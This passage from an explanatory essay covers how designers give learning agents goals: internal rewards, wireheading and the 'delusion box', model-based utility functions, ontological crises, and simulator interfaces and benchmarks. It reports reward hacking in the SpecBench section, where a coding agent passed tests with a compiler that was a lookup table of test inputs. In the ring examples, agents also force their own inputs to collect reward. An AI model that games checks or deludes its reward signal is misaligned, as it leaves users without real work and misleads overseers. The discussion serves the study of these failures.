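An example with H = 1 is the automaton that was undecided between the switch and the ring, with one input bit in ten flipped. After the inputs dark and lit, it raised the switch's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. It now emits 0 and receives lit. The old weights gave this input a probability of 0.5 and the new ones 0.82, so the reward for the update is ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49. If it keeps emitting 0 and receiving lit, the rewards for the next two updates are 0.08 and 0.01. The flipped bits still make one prediction in ten wrong, but learning can't correct these errors, and the rewards shrink towards zero.

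With no other reward, the automaton then has no reason to do anything in particular. It has learned that it is on the switch, and it values light and dark equally. Csaky's full objective also subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering, which would favour doing as little as possible once there is nothing left to learn.

Csaky predicts that in richer worlds an agent that improves its predictions will also tend to gain control over its surroundings. He presents this as a hypothesis in a research agenda, to be tested in later experiments, and specifies what would count against it, such as better prediction with no gain in control on important tasks. The hypothesis clearly won't hold in some worlds, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without being able to affect it.

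### When the designer wants something else

A designer usually wants a particular result rather than learning progress itself. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that giving the agent the designer's own goal as its reward can be a mistake if the agent has limited foresight, memory or accuracy. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximize. The best internal reward is the one that leads this particular agent to score highest on the objective reward.

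Their main test world is a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. The agent, a bird, looks for a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise.

In the first experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With the designer's reward, a bird too far from the worm moved at random because none of its plans reached a reward. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This made it explore systematically. With the best weighting of worms and bonus, the bird did at least as well as with the designer's reward at every planning depth, and at some depths it matched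 or beat a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. The bonus didn't help at depth 0, where the bird did no planning, or at depths of 8 or more, where it could foresee reaching a worm from anywhere.

Three further experiments replaced the limit on planning with other limits. In one, the bird saw the worm only when it stood on the same square. In another, the bird's location sensor gave the same reading for both squares of a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, which the bird's model could not represent because it treated the bird's movement as independent of the worm's position. In the dark room and fan experiments, the internal reward included a penalty for going where the model had recently been wrong and a bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried.

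| Worms eaten per 10,000 steps | Unseen worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 60 | 44 | 18 |
| Designer's reward | 0.09 | 138 | 335 |
| Best internal reward | 745 | 895 | 806 |
| Reference agent | 1,153 | 903 | 826 |

The reference agent for the unseen worm kept track of which corridors it had already checked. For the other two worlds, the reference agent was the best agent that took the long way round the difficult squares.

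The bird with the designer's reward kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The internal reward made the bird avoid the room but didn't repair the model. Likewise, the bonus for neglected actions kept the first bird moving between corridors even though its model could not predict where the worm was. That bird's best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus, so it was built mostly to pursue something the designer didn't want for its own sake.

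Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no such limits should gain nothing from a substitute reward, since it can already maximize the designer's. The results at depths of 8 and above support this. The best reward therefore depends on both the agent and the world, and a designer who improves the agent's planning or memory may have to choose a new reward.

The rewards transferred well between the two worlds where Sorg and colleagues tried this. The bird got 896 worms in the dark room with the reward tuned for the fan, and 782 at the fan with the reward tuned for the dark room. But the worlds were small and closely related, and the bird was the same in both.

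To find these rewards, Sorg and colleagues ran simulated birds with many different weights and kept the weights that led to the most worms. That search needed the worlds, or simulators of them, and code that counted worms. Singh and colleagues give evolution the same role, since it selects reward functions by how many offspring their owners leave. Once the automaton has its payoff function, a simulator doesn't need scoring code, but a designer who chooses the payoff function by this kind of search has to write scoring code first.

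## Can a payoff over inputs and internal state be about the world?

A designer who tunes a payoff function in a simulator can count worms by reading the simulator's variables. The finished automaton has only its inputs and internal state, so any function it computes, including its payoff, is a function of these. A designer can give it the goal "be in cell 0" only as a rule about what it has received and stored.

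This argument is correct about what a payoff is computed from, but it doesn't settle what the payoff measures. A ship's navigator also has only instruments and notes, and uses them to work out the ship's position. If the compass is faulty, the navigator can calculate perfectly and still run the ship onto the rocks. Similarly, a designer usually wants something to be true in the world, and an automaton can receive the right inputs even when it is false.

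### Forcing the light

In a variant of the ring with one lamp, the automaton has a second output bit. When this bit is 1, the next input is lit wherever the automaton is, and when it is 0, the input comes from the lamp as before. In the loop's notation, the world's state now includes the last value of the bit, so that O can depend on it. The designer wants the automaton to be in cell 0 and has chosen a payoff of 1 for lit and 0 for dark, because on the original ring the input was lit only in cell 0.

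Suppose the automaton is in cell 2:

| Policy | Next four inputs | Payoff over 100 steps | Steps spent in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to cell 0 and stay | dark, lit, lit, lit | 99 | 99 |
| Stay in cell 2 and force | lit, lit, lit, lit | 100 | 0 |

The automaton could also walk while forcing, but doing so would not raise its payoff. One point in a hundred is a small advantage, and a poor learner might miss it. But if the lamp fails one step in ten, forcing earns 1 per step and cell 0 only 0.9, so even an automaton already where the designer wants it should start forcing.

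Computing the payoff from a bodily need doesn't help. The automaton with an energy store can now stand in cell 2 and force every third input, which gives it the pattern of light that was impossible on the ring. Its average payoff rises from −8/9 to −2/3 even though it never goes near the lamp.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) generalize this example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by placing a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the program can replace the observation coming from the world with any other. They then ask which of four ideal agents would use the box, assuming that the agent has already explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. They offer arguments rather than full proofs.

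The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt yields no reward when there is no box. Not trying is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 for r = 0.5.

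AIXI is an agent of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as treating all computable reward functions and all computable laws as hypotheses. On the ring, it could consider both "reward comes from being in cell 0" and "reward comes from a lit reading". A single forced reward in cell 2 refutes the first hypothesis. But AIXI maximizes the reward it expects to receive, so this only confirms to it that forcing is a way to get reward.

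The goal-seeking agent receives a single reward when its observations satisfy some condition, and the reward halves with each step of delay. Let m be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the condition, and n the number of steps the agent needs to satisfy it without the box. The agent uses the box when P exceeds 2^(m−n). For an agent in cell 2 with the goal "receive light", m is 1 and n is 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

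The prediction-seeking agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. It can program the box to emit a sequence it already knows, and Ring and Orseau argue that it will, because it makes fewer errors discovering that there is a box than it would learning everything behind it.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its payoff is higher when its history was less probable under its prior, so it looks for inputs that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible. Once it knows about the box, inputs it writes itself rule out no more worlds. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't use the box constantly, and suggest that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI. Most designers, though, want something other than knowledge. On the ring, this agent would work out the four cells and then have no reason to stay in cell 0.

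The box also affects how much each agent can still observe. A reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. The same happens to the ring's automaton when it forces its input, because it has only one input bit.

### A compiler that was a lookup table

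Trained agents also sometimes score well without doing the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run while revising its code. The visible tests check features one at a time, such as individual database commands. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, and the specification warns that users will combine them.

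The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its search for better versions. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the gap. One agent's compiler was 2,900 lines of code that stored the test inputs in a table.

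Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but not together may be unfinished. Stronger models had smaller differences, as one would expect if lack of skill explains part of them. The lookup table is harder to excuse. The agent that made it didn't falsify its inputs, since the tests really ran and passed, but the visible tests couldn't distinguish what it built from a compiler.

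### Paying for outputs as well as inputs

A designer who knows about the forcing bit can have the internal state record the last output, so that the payoff is 1 only when the input is lit and the automaton did not force it. Forcing in cell 2 then earns nothing, and walking to cell 0 still earns 99 points in 100 steps.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow payoffs like this in a version of AIXI that replaces total reward with any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. "Continuous" means that for any positive amount, however small, there is a step after which events can change the utility by no more than that amount. A count of unforced lights qualifies if later lights are worth less and less. They prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

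If the payoff function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In one example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first emits a 1. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

Some of AIXI's candidate programs stop producing inputs after a finite number of steps, so the designer must also decide what value to give a history that ends early. One convention treats the break as the agent's death and adds up the payoffs until then. An agent whose payoffs are all negative would then gain by dying early. The energy-store payoff −|e − 5| is never positive, so it could have this effect. Adding 10 to every payoff would make survival worthwhile again as long as the store stayed within 10 of its target. If histories never end, the same change does not affect which policy is best.

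Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the break as ignorance about what comes next. Their decision rule assumes the worst continuation, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

Letting payoff depend on any history still leaves two problems. First, the designer has to know what the forcing bit does in order to exclude it, and in a complicated world nobody can list every sequence of outputs that would produce the right inputs for the wrong reasons. Second, any given history has the same probability in equivalent worlds, so on the ring with two lamps no utility over histories can reward cell 0 without rewarding cell 2 equally.

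### Scoring what the model implies

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way for the agent to discover for itself which inputs are misleading. The agent first learns a model of its world from its actions and observations. The designer's score then applies to the model's hidden states:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) v(h, z), summed over z.

Here q is the most probable model given the history h, z is a possible sequence of hidden states in that model, and v is the score for h and z together. U is still a function of internal state, because the model and its probabilities are stored there. If v is 1 when the automaton is in cell 0, and 0 otherwise, then U is b(0), the probability the automaton assigns to being in cell 0.

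Suppose the automaton has learned how the ring and the forcing bit work, and knows it is in cell 2. If it forces the light, the model still places it in cell 2, so its payoff is 0. If it walks, it earns 0 and then 1 on every later step.

Forcing doesn't help when the automaton is unsure of its position, either. The expected value of b(0) after an output y is

Σ e(x | h, y) b′(0), summed over x, which equals Σ T(0 | w, y) b(w), summed over w.

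The two sides are equal because Bayes' rule divides by e(x | h, y) to obtain b′, and the probabilities O of the possible inputs add up to 1. The right-hand side contains T but not O. An output can therefore raise the payoff the automaton expects at the next step by changing where the automaton is, but not by changing only what it receives.

Forcing the input can lower later payoffs because it hides information. Suppose whenever the automaton tries to stay put, it slips one cell forward one time in a hundred. If it watches the lamp, it notices each slip at once and walks the three steps back, so it is in cell 0 for 100 steps out of every 103, or 97% of the time. If it forces the input forever, it loses track of its slips, and no policy can keep it in cell 0 more than a quarter of the time in the long run.

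Hibbard demonstrates the same effect in two small worlds. In one, a hidden bit takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent earns a point when its action matches the bit's next value. An agent that watches the bit is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its own input, it averages 0.5. The agent can learn that the bit is separate from its input by overwriting the input for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something must have stored it.

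Hibbard describes these as examples, not as a proof for a broad class of agents. He also points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world doesn't need to keep observing. On a ring without slips, an automaton that knows it is in cell 0 would lose nothing by forcing the light, though forcing it would do no harm in that case.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion using a different formalism that separates the world's inner state from any distortion of the agent's observations. A utility that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to delude itself, while one that depends on the observed reward gives it a strong incentive to do so. According to a footnote in the paper, Hibbard regards his own functions as different in spirit.

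A payoff based on the world model lacks one protection that the energy store had. The designer could prevent learning from altering the store, but learning has to change the world model. The model must therefore change only in response to how its predictions turn out, and never because a change would raise the payoff. Otherwise, the automaton could get the maximum payoff by changing its model to place itself in cell 0, wherever it actually was.

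### Finding the goal inside the model

The designer cannot write b(0) into the program in advance, because a learned model has no variable labelled "cell 0". Hibbard instead has the designer write a specification that the agent later matches to its model. In his example with the random bit, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", which matches the hidden bit rather than the input that the agent can overwrite. The agent spends an initial period only learning its model, then switches to the designer's goal.

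A specification may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard therefore distinguishes three levels of prior knowledge. If the designer knows the world completely, as in chess, the goal can refer to a model written in advance. If the designer knows something about the world, specifications may work, and Hibbard puts the physical world in this category. A designer might specify a person by name, address and photographs, and ask the agent to keep that person healthy. If the designer knows nothing about the world, a model-based payoff is impossible. Hibbard adds that using a reward doesn't avoid this problem, because if the world accurately signals what the agent should be doing, the designer knows a great deal about it.

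On the ring, a specification can use Littman and Sutton's predictions, which refer only to inputs and outputs. For example, the payoff can be the stored prediction for the test "stay without forcing: lit", which is 1 in cell 0 and 0 in the other cells, whatever the current input is. But the test uses the forcing bit, so the test's designer has to know about that bit, and on the ring with two lamps the test would also succeed in cell 2.

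The model also has to be right about what forcing does. Suppose the automaton favours a model in which the second bit moves it to cell 0 and leaves it there. It would then force, believing that this took it to cell 0. Releasing the bit in cell 2 would refute this model, because the next input would be dark, but an automaton that never releases the bit would never find out. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, and replies that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

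That reply doesn't cover models that no experience can refute. Suppose there is a world where the second bit moves the automaton to cell 0 and keeps it there for as long as the bit is 1. On release, the automaton lands wherever its steps would otherwise have taken it. Every sequence of outputs gives the same inputs in this world as in the one where the bit only overrides the reading, so the two are interface-equivalent. Holding the bit at 1 does what the designer asked for in the first world but achieves nothing in the second. The automaton's choice between them depends entirely on its prior, and a preference for short programs gives little guidance because the two worlds take about the same number of words to describe.

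In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) agrees that a utility function would ideally be defined on the actual state of the world. He considers this impossible because agents have no direct access to that state, and regards the learned model as the best available substitute. A model-based payoff can therefore be about the lamp, the slips and anything else that affects what the automaton would receive under some sequence of outputs. Where equivalent worlds differ, the designer has to supply the answer through the prior.

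### When a better model has no place for the goal

A goal written for one model may also lose its meaning when the agent adopts another. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

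An agent whose goal refers only to its inputs avoids an ontological crisis, since its possible inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He instead proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one.

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. A map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second map ψ goes from old to new. (He writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The score of a new state is the average of the old states' scores, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them. He chooses the maps so that each model simulates the other as well as possible. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new transition laws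 for some action, then translating a new state into the old model, applying T₀ and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying T₁ directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations.

He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how badly one probability distribution approximates another. When the correct result is certain and the translation gives it probability p, the divergence is −ln p.

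De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search that started from random maps found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The right end kept its score of 1, and every other cell scored 0.

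That is the sensible result, but the example is easy. The agent can see the right-hand end, so a payoff over inputs would have given the same goal without any translation. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

The ring with two lamps is a harder case. Suppose the automaton's goal is to be in cell 0, and it then replaces the ring with the simpler switch. To match the observations, ψ must send cells 0 and 2 to "on", and cells 1 and 3 to "off". In the other direction, let φ send "on" to cell 0 with probability p and to cell 2 with probability 1 − p. An automaton that stays in cell 0 should still be there after translation to the switch and back, but this happens only with probability p. For cell 2 the probability is 1 − p. The penalty −ln p − ln(1 − p) is smallest at p = 1/2, and the steps into cells 0 and 2 give the same sum. So "on" gets a score of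 1/2 and "off" a score of 0. The automaton's goal is well defined again, but it is now about light, and cell 2 satisfies it as well as cell 0 does.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents that make the same predictions with different hidden variables. Under these conditions, one agent's variables must be functions of the other's. The guarantee still holds if the conditions are met only approximately. On the ring with two lamps, the cell determines the switch's position, but not vice versa. An automaton can therefore translate the goal "be in the light" from either model to the other, but translating "be in cell 0" to the switch model and back loses the difference between cells 0 and 2.

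## Will the same automaton work in every simulator?

Each simulator stores its world in its own variables and accepts its own commands. A simulator of the ring might store a cell number and accept the words "forward" and "wait", while the automaton receives one bit and emits one bit. The automaton therefore needs an adapter, which is code that translates the simulator's variables into the automaton's input list and the automaton's output list into the simulator's commands.

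Let M(w, c) be the state that follows state w when the simulator receives command c. Let α translate the simulator's state into an input, and let β translate an output into a command. The automaton's world then has the laws

T(w, y) = M(w, β(y)) and O(w) = α(w).

The automaton's world is the simulator and the adapter together, so a new adapter can change its world even if the simulator stays the same.

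### Reset and step

Connecting 10 learning programs to 10 simulators could take 100 adapters. If they all share a convention, each program and simulator needs to implement it only once.

RL-Glue, an early convention of this kind, requires every simulator to provide two routines. One starts an episode and returns the first observation. The other takes an action, advances the world by one step and returns a reward and the next observation. The agent also has two routines, one for choosing its first action and one for choosing each later action from the latest reward and observation. A separate experiment program connects the two sides and measures performance.

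RL-Glue doesn't require the simulator to reveal its laws. Before the first step, the simulator may send a description of the possible actions, observations and rewards, which the agent can ignore. A simulator may also have a routine for saving its current state. The documentation suggests that this routine return only a key to the saved state, partly to keep the agent from accessing the state directly.

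OpenAI released a similar convention, Gym, in 2016. Calling "reset" starts an episode, and calling "step" carries out one action. According to *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022), Gym let researchers compare algorithms on a wide range of environments without any integration work, but it supported only one agent at a time. Its successor, Gymnasium, is meant to make environments and training algorithms interoperable, according to Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues in *Gymnasium* (2024). Gymnasium's "step" also distinguishes an episode that has reached its end from one that has run out of time. This matters because a learner balancing a pole can earn no more reward once the pole has fallen, but could have earned more if the pole was still upright at the time limit.

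In all three conventions the reward comes from the simulator. As *Fitness Approximation through Machine Learning* (2023) notes, each Gymnasium environment defines its own observations, actions and rewards. *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019) wraps a physics simulator in the same style and adds a routine that reshapes the reward before the agent receives it. An automaton that computes its own payoff can discard the simulator's reward. *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020) used Gym to copy other agents, good or bad, from records of what they observed and did, which doesn't depend on high rewards.

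### Four numbers or 235,200 bits

These conventions standardize the routines but not the length of the lists. Pole balancing, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a hinged pole upright, supplies four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. It accepts two commands, push left and push right. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, and the console accepts 18 commands. An automaton with fixed input and output lengths needs an adapter to work with both.

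The simplest adapter pads the shorter list with zeros. At 32 bits per number, pole balancing would fill 128 of the 235,200 places. The outputs are harder to adapt. If two of the automaton's 18 outputs mean "left" and "right", an automaton that chooses at random will pick one of them on only one step in nine. The adapter must choose a push on the other steps, because pole balancing has no command for doing nothing. It could repeat the last push or push in a random direction, and these choices give the automaton different worlds to learn.

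Masking adds a second list that marks which inputs and outputs are in use, so the automaton doesn't have to discover by trial and error that 16 of its outputs are useless. But the same place in the list can still mean different things. If the first place contains the cart's position in one simulator and the colour of the top-left pixel in the other, what the automaton learns about it in one will mislead it in the other. The mask also identifies the simulator, so the automaton can learn one rule for four active inputs and an unrelated rule for 235,200, which would effectively make it two automata.

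A third solution is to give the automaton a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, like the agent that Dong and colleagues imagined at a computer terminal. Most software for people already has this interface, so one adapter works for much of it, and the first place in the list is always the top-left pixel. But this interface gives the automaton more work. A single picture of the cart and pole doesn't show their speeds, so a policy that could have relied on the current input now has to remember earlier pictures. The automaton also has to find the pole among tens of thousands of pixels. If a simulator has no screen, someone has to write a display for it.

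Observations can vary in length if they are sent as tokens, the units in which language models process text. The adapter translates everything into tokens from one vocabulary and sends them one at a time, so each input has the same length in every simulator and a large observation takes more steps to arrive. An automaton whose internal state can hold only a certain number of tokens will still store fewer observations if each one is long.

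### What an adapter hides or gives away

For the ring with one lamp, the adapter could send the lamp's bit, the cell number or the number of steps to the light. If it sends the bit, the automaton needs a counter to track its position. If it sends the cell number, the automaton needs no memory but still has to learn which cell is lit. If it sends the number of steps to the light, the policy is obvious because the programmer has already worked out the route.

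An adapter also affects which situations an automaton treats as similar if the automaton counts differing digits, as STeLLA did. If the adapter sends the cell number as two bits in ordinary binary, the cells are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so neighbouring cells 1 and 2 differ in both bits, as do neighbours 3 and 0. In a Gray code, the cells are 00, 01, 11 and 10, and every pair of neighbours differs in one bit. If the adapter gives each cell its own bit, the cells are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Any two cells then differ in two bits, so the automaton cannot tell from the count which cells are neighbours.

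The length of a step can change the apparent shape of the world. If the adapter runs each command twice before it reads the lamp, an output of 1 moves the automaton two cells forward. An automaton that starts in cell 0 then visits only cells 0 and 2, and its input switches between lit and dark whenever it moves, so the ring with one lamp is interface-equivalent to the switch. An automaton that starts in cell 1 visits only cells 1 and 3, and its input is always dark. If the adapter runs each command four times, every move ends where it began, so the input never changes.

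Researchers routinely make such choices. DeepMind's DQN program, which learned to play 49 Atari games in 2015, received the latest four pictures at a time, shrunken and in grey, which showed which way things were moving. It chose a new action only on every fourth frame. DQN's designers also reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1 to keep rewards on a common scale, so the program couldn't tell a large reward from a small one.

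Timing matters in physical machines too. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without waiting for its own next response. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but the model was the same throughout, so it's hard to attribute the improvement to anything except the new controls.

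### Letting a language model write the adapter

If adapters contain so much knowledge, perhaps a program could find them. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) tried this with a system called LIMEN. Their "interface" is a pair of functions. One turns the simulator's state into the agent's observation, and the other computes a reward. The first is the input half of an adapter, α. The agent's outputs and their meanings stayed fixed.

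Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote both functions as short Python programs. The observation could contain up to 512 numbers. LIMEN trained new agents from scratch with each pair of functions and measured how often the agents succeeded. It then gave the language model these results, along with error messages from crashed programs, and the model wrote an improved pair. Each search tried 30 pairs. LIMEN stored good programs of different sizes and complexity to keep the search from refining a single idea.

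Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on five tasks. They retrained the best pair for each task ten times with new random starts:

| Task | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | Pick up a specified object among others in a 9 × 9 grid within 80 steps | 99% |
| Medium grid | Put one specified object next to another in the same time | 99% |
| Hard grid | Complete a series of subgoals across several rooms within 400 steps | 85% |
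| Robot arm | Follow a moving point for 500 steps with an average error below 2 cm | 45% |
| Four-legged robot | Survive 500 steps of sideways pushes and stay within 10 cm of the start on average | 48% |

With the simulator's raw observations and a reward only for success, agents failed on everything except the easy grid. The raw observation in the grid tasks was a 7 × 7 view around the agent. When LIMEN kept this view and could change only the reward, the success rate was only 19% on the medium grid and 1% on the hard one. The observation programs LIMEN wrote often included features an engineer would probably have chosen too: relative positions, distances and directions, and a record of which stage of the task the agent had reached.

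The robot arm mainly needed a better reward. Searching for observations alone gave 0%, while searching for rewards alone gave 70%, well above the 45% from searching for both. Jaswal and colleagues suggest that the observations LIMEN wrote for the arm were needlessly complicated. Each restricted search failed badly on at least one task, so their claim that observations and rewards benefit from being designed together holds for the set of tasks as a whole, but not for every task in it.

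The language model's general knowledge wasn't enough without feedback from training. When it wrote 30 pairs for each task independently, average success was 2.1% on the medium grid and 0.8% on the hard one. Even with feedback, three of five separate searches on the hard grid never reached 10% success. The other two found pairs that reached 76% and 69%.

Jaswal and colleagues also kept the programs for the four-legged robot, doubled the force of the pushes and trained new agents. Success fell from 50.3% to 17.8%. It's unclear how much of the drop was due to the programs, because stronger pushes make the task harder whatever the agent observes, and there was no new search to compare against.

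LIMEN reads the simulator's hidden variables to write α, so on the ring it could send the cell number. A robot outside a simulator has no such variables. LIMEN also needs a reliable test of success to compare its candidates. An automaton with an internal payoff can run without scoring code, but a search for its adapter needs that code, as does Sorg and colleagues' search for the bird's reward.

### Copying the program or copying its settings

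How general an automaton is depends on what stays the same when it moves to another simulator. An engineer might keep only the program, the program and its settings, or the trained weights as well. The other simulator may be one the automaton has trained on, or one whose rules it has not learned.

To run in different simulators, a program mostly just has to follow the convention. For example, a program that ignores its inputs and emits random outputs runs in every Gymnasium environment. But the same program can produce different automata. Many learning programs read the lengths of the simulator's lists and then build a neural network to fit, so identical code can produce automata of different sizes for balancing the pole and playing Atari.

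Learning well with the same settings is harder. MC-AIXI-CTW played nine games with one program, but its designers adjusted the settings for each. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, used a single configuration on more than 150 tasks and outperformed specialized methods across them. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, where DreamerV3 was the first program to collect a diamond without examples of human play or a graded series of tasks.

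DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. Its settings transfer largely because of how it handles scale. A learning rate that suits rewards near 1 can be disastrous for rewards near 1,000,000, so DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. Small numbers hardly change, and negative numbers keep their sign. DreamerV3 also divides the total rewards it expects by their typical range. It skips this step when the range is already small, to avoid magnifying noise when rewards are rare.

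However, DreamerV3 starts each task with untrained weights, so its results don't show that learning Minecraft helps it play Atari, though they are strong evidence that one learning procedure suits many worlds. Researchers had also prepared the adapters. In Minecraft, the agent could craft a tool with a single command, while a human player has to arrange items with a mouse. It also received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond.

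### One set of weights

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, used one set of about 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, holding a conversation, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its adapter translated everything into tokens. Text became pieces of words, pictures became square patches, and each continuous number, such as a joint angle, went into one of 1,024 bins.

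Gato learned by imitating records of experts, mostly programs that had each mastered one task. It scored more than half the expert's score on over 450 of the tasks. For tasks outside its training set, DeepMind gave it new demonstrations and trained it further. Its earlier training helped on some of these but not on the Atari game Boxing, possibly because Boxing looks so different from the rest of its data. Gato showed early on that one network could work in many known simulators, and later systems have gone well beyond it.

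Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses the Gemini language model to control a character in three-dimensional games. It receives the screen image and a person's instructions, and it acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Because this adapter is the same for every game, trying SIMA 2 in a new one requires no new input or output code. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA. It could also carry out tasks in games it had not trained on, though a person still told it what to do in each one.

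General-purpose language models have since started to control robots. Laurente-Ticong describes a test, published by the firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, in which nine models operated a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. The models had five practice runs at each task, during which they could save instructions for themselves, and were then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they loaded five dishes in total.

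Anthropic claims that its model Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. A language model's training data probably contains many descriptions of robots, rooms and bottles, so even without explicit training, the model probably starts with some knowledge of these worlds. In the humanoid test, the models also relied on a separate controller to keep the robot on its feet.

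### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can cope with a world without being told the rules. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games, and people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them.

The agent observes a grid of up to 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, though most games use only some of these. All the games share this interface, so no adapter has to pad or redraw anything. The agent must discover what each key does and what counts as winning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each action returns only a text version of the picture and the current level number. The agent receives no score and isn't told how the scoring works, so a rise in the level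 number is its only explicit sign of progress.

The scoring rewards agents that need little experience. The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gives the formula for one level as

score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Exploratory moves count like any others, but thinking between moves is not counted. Later levels carry more weight. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, even though humans can solve all of them.

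An agent can get the same total score by finishing every level slowly or by failing some levels. It would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, because (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also score 62.7% by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest.

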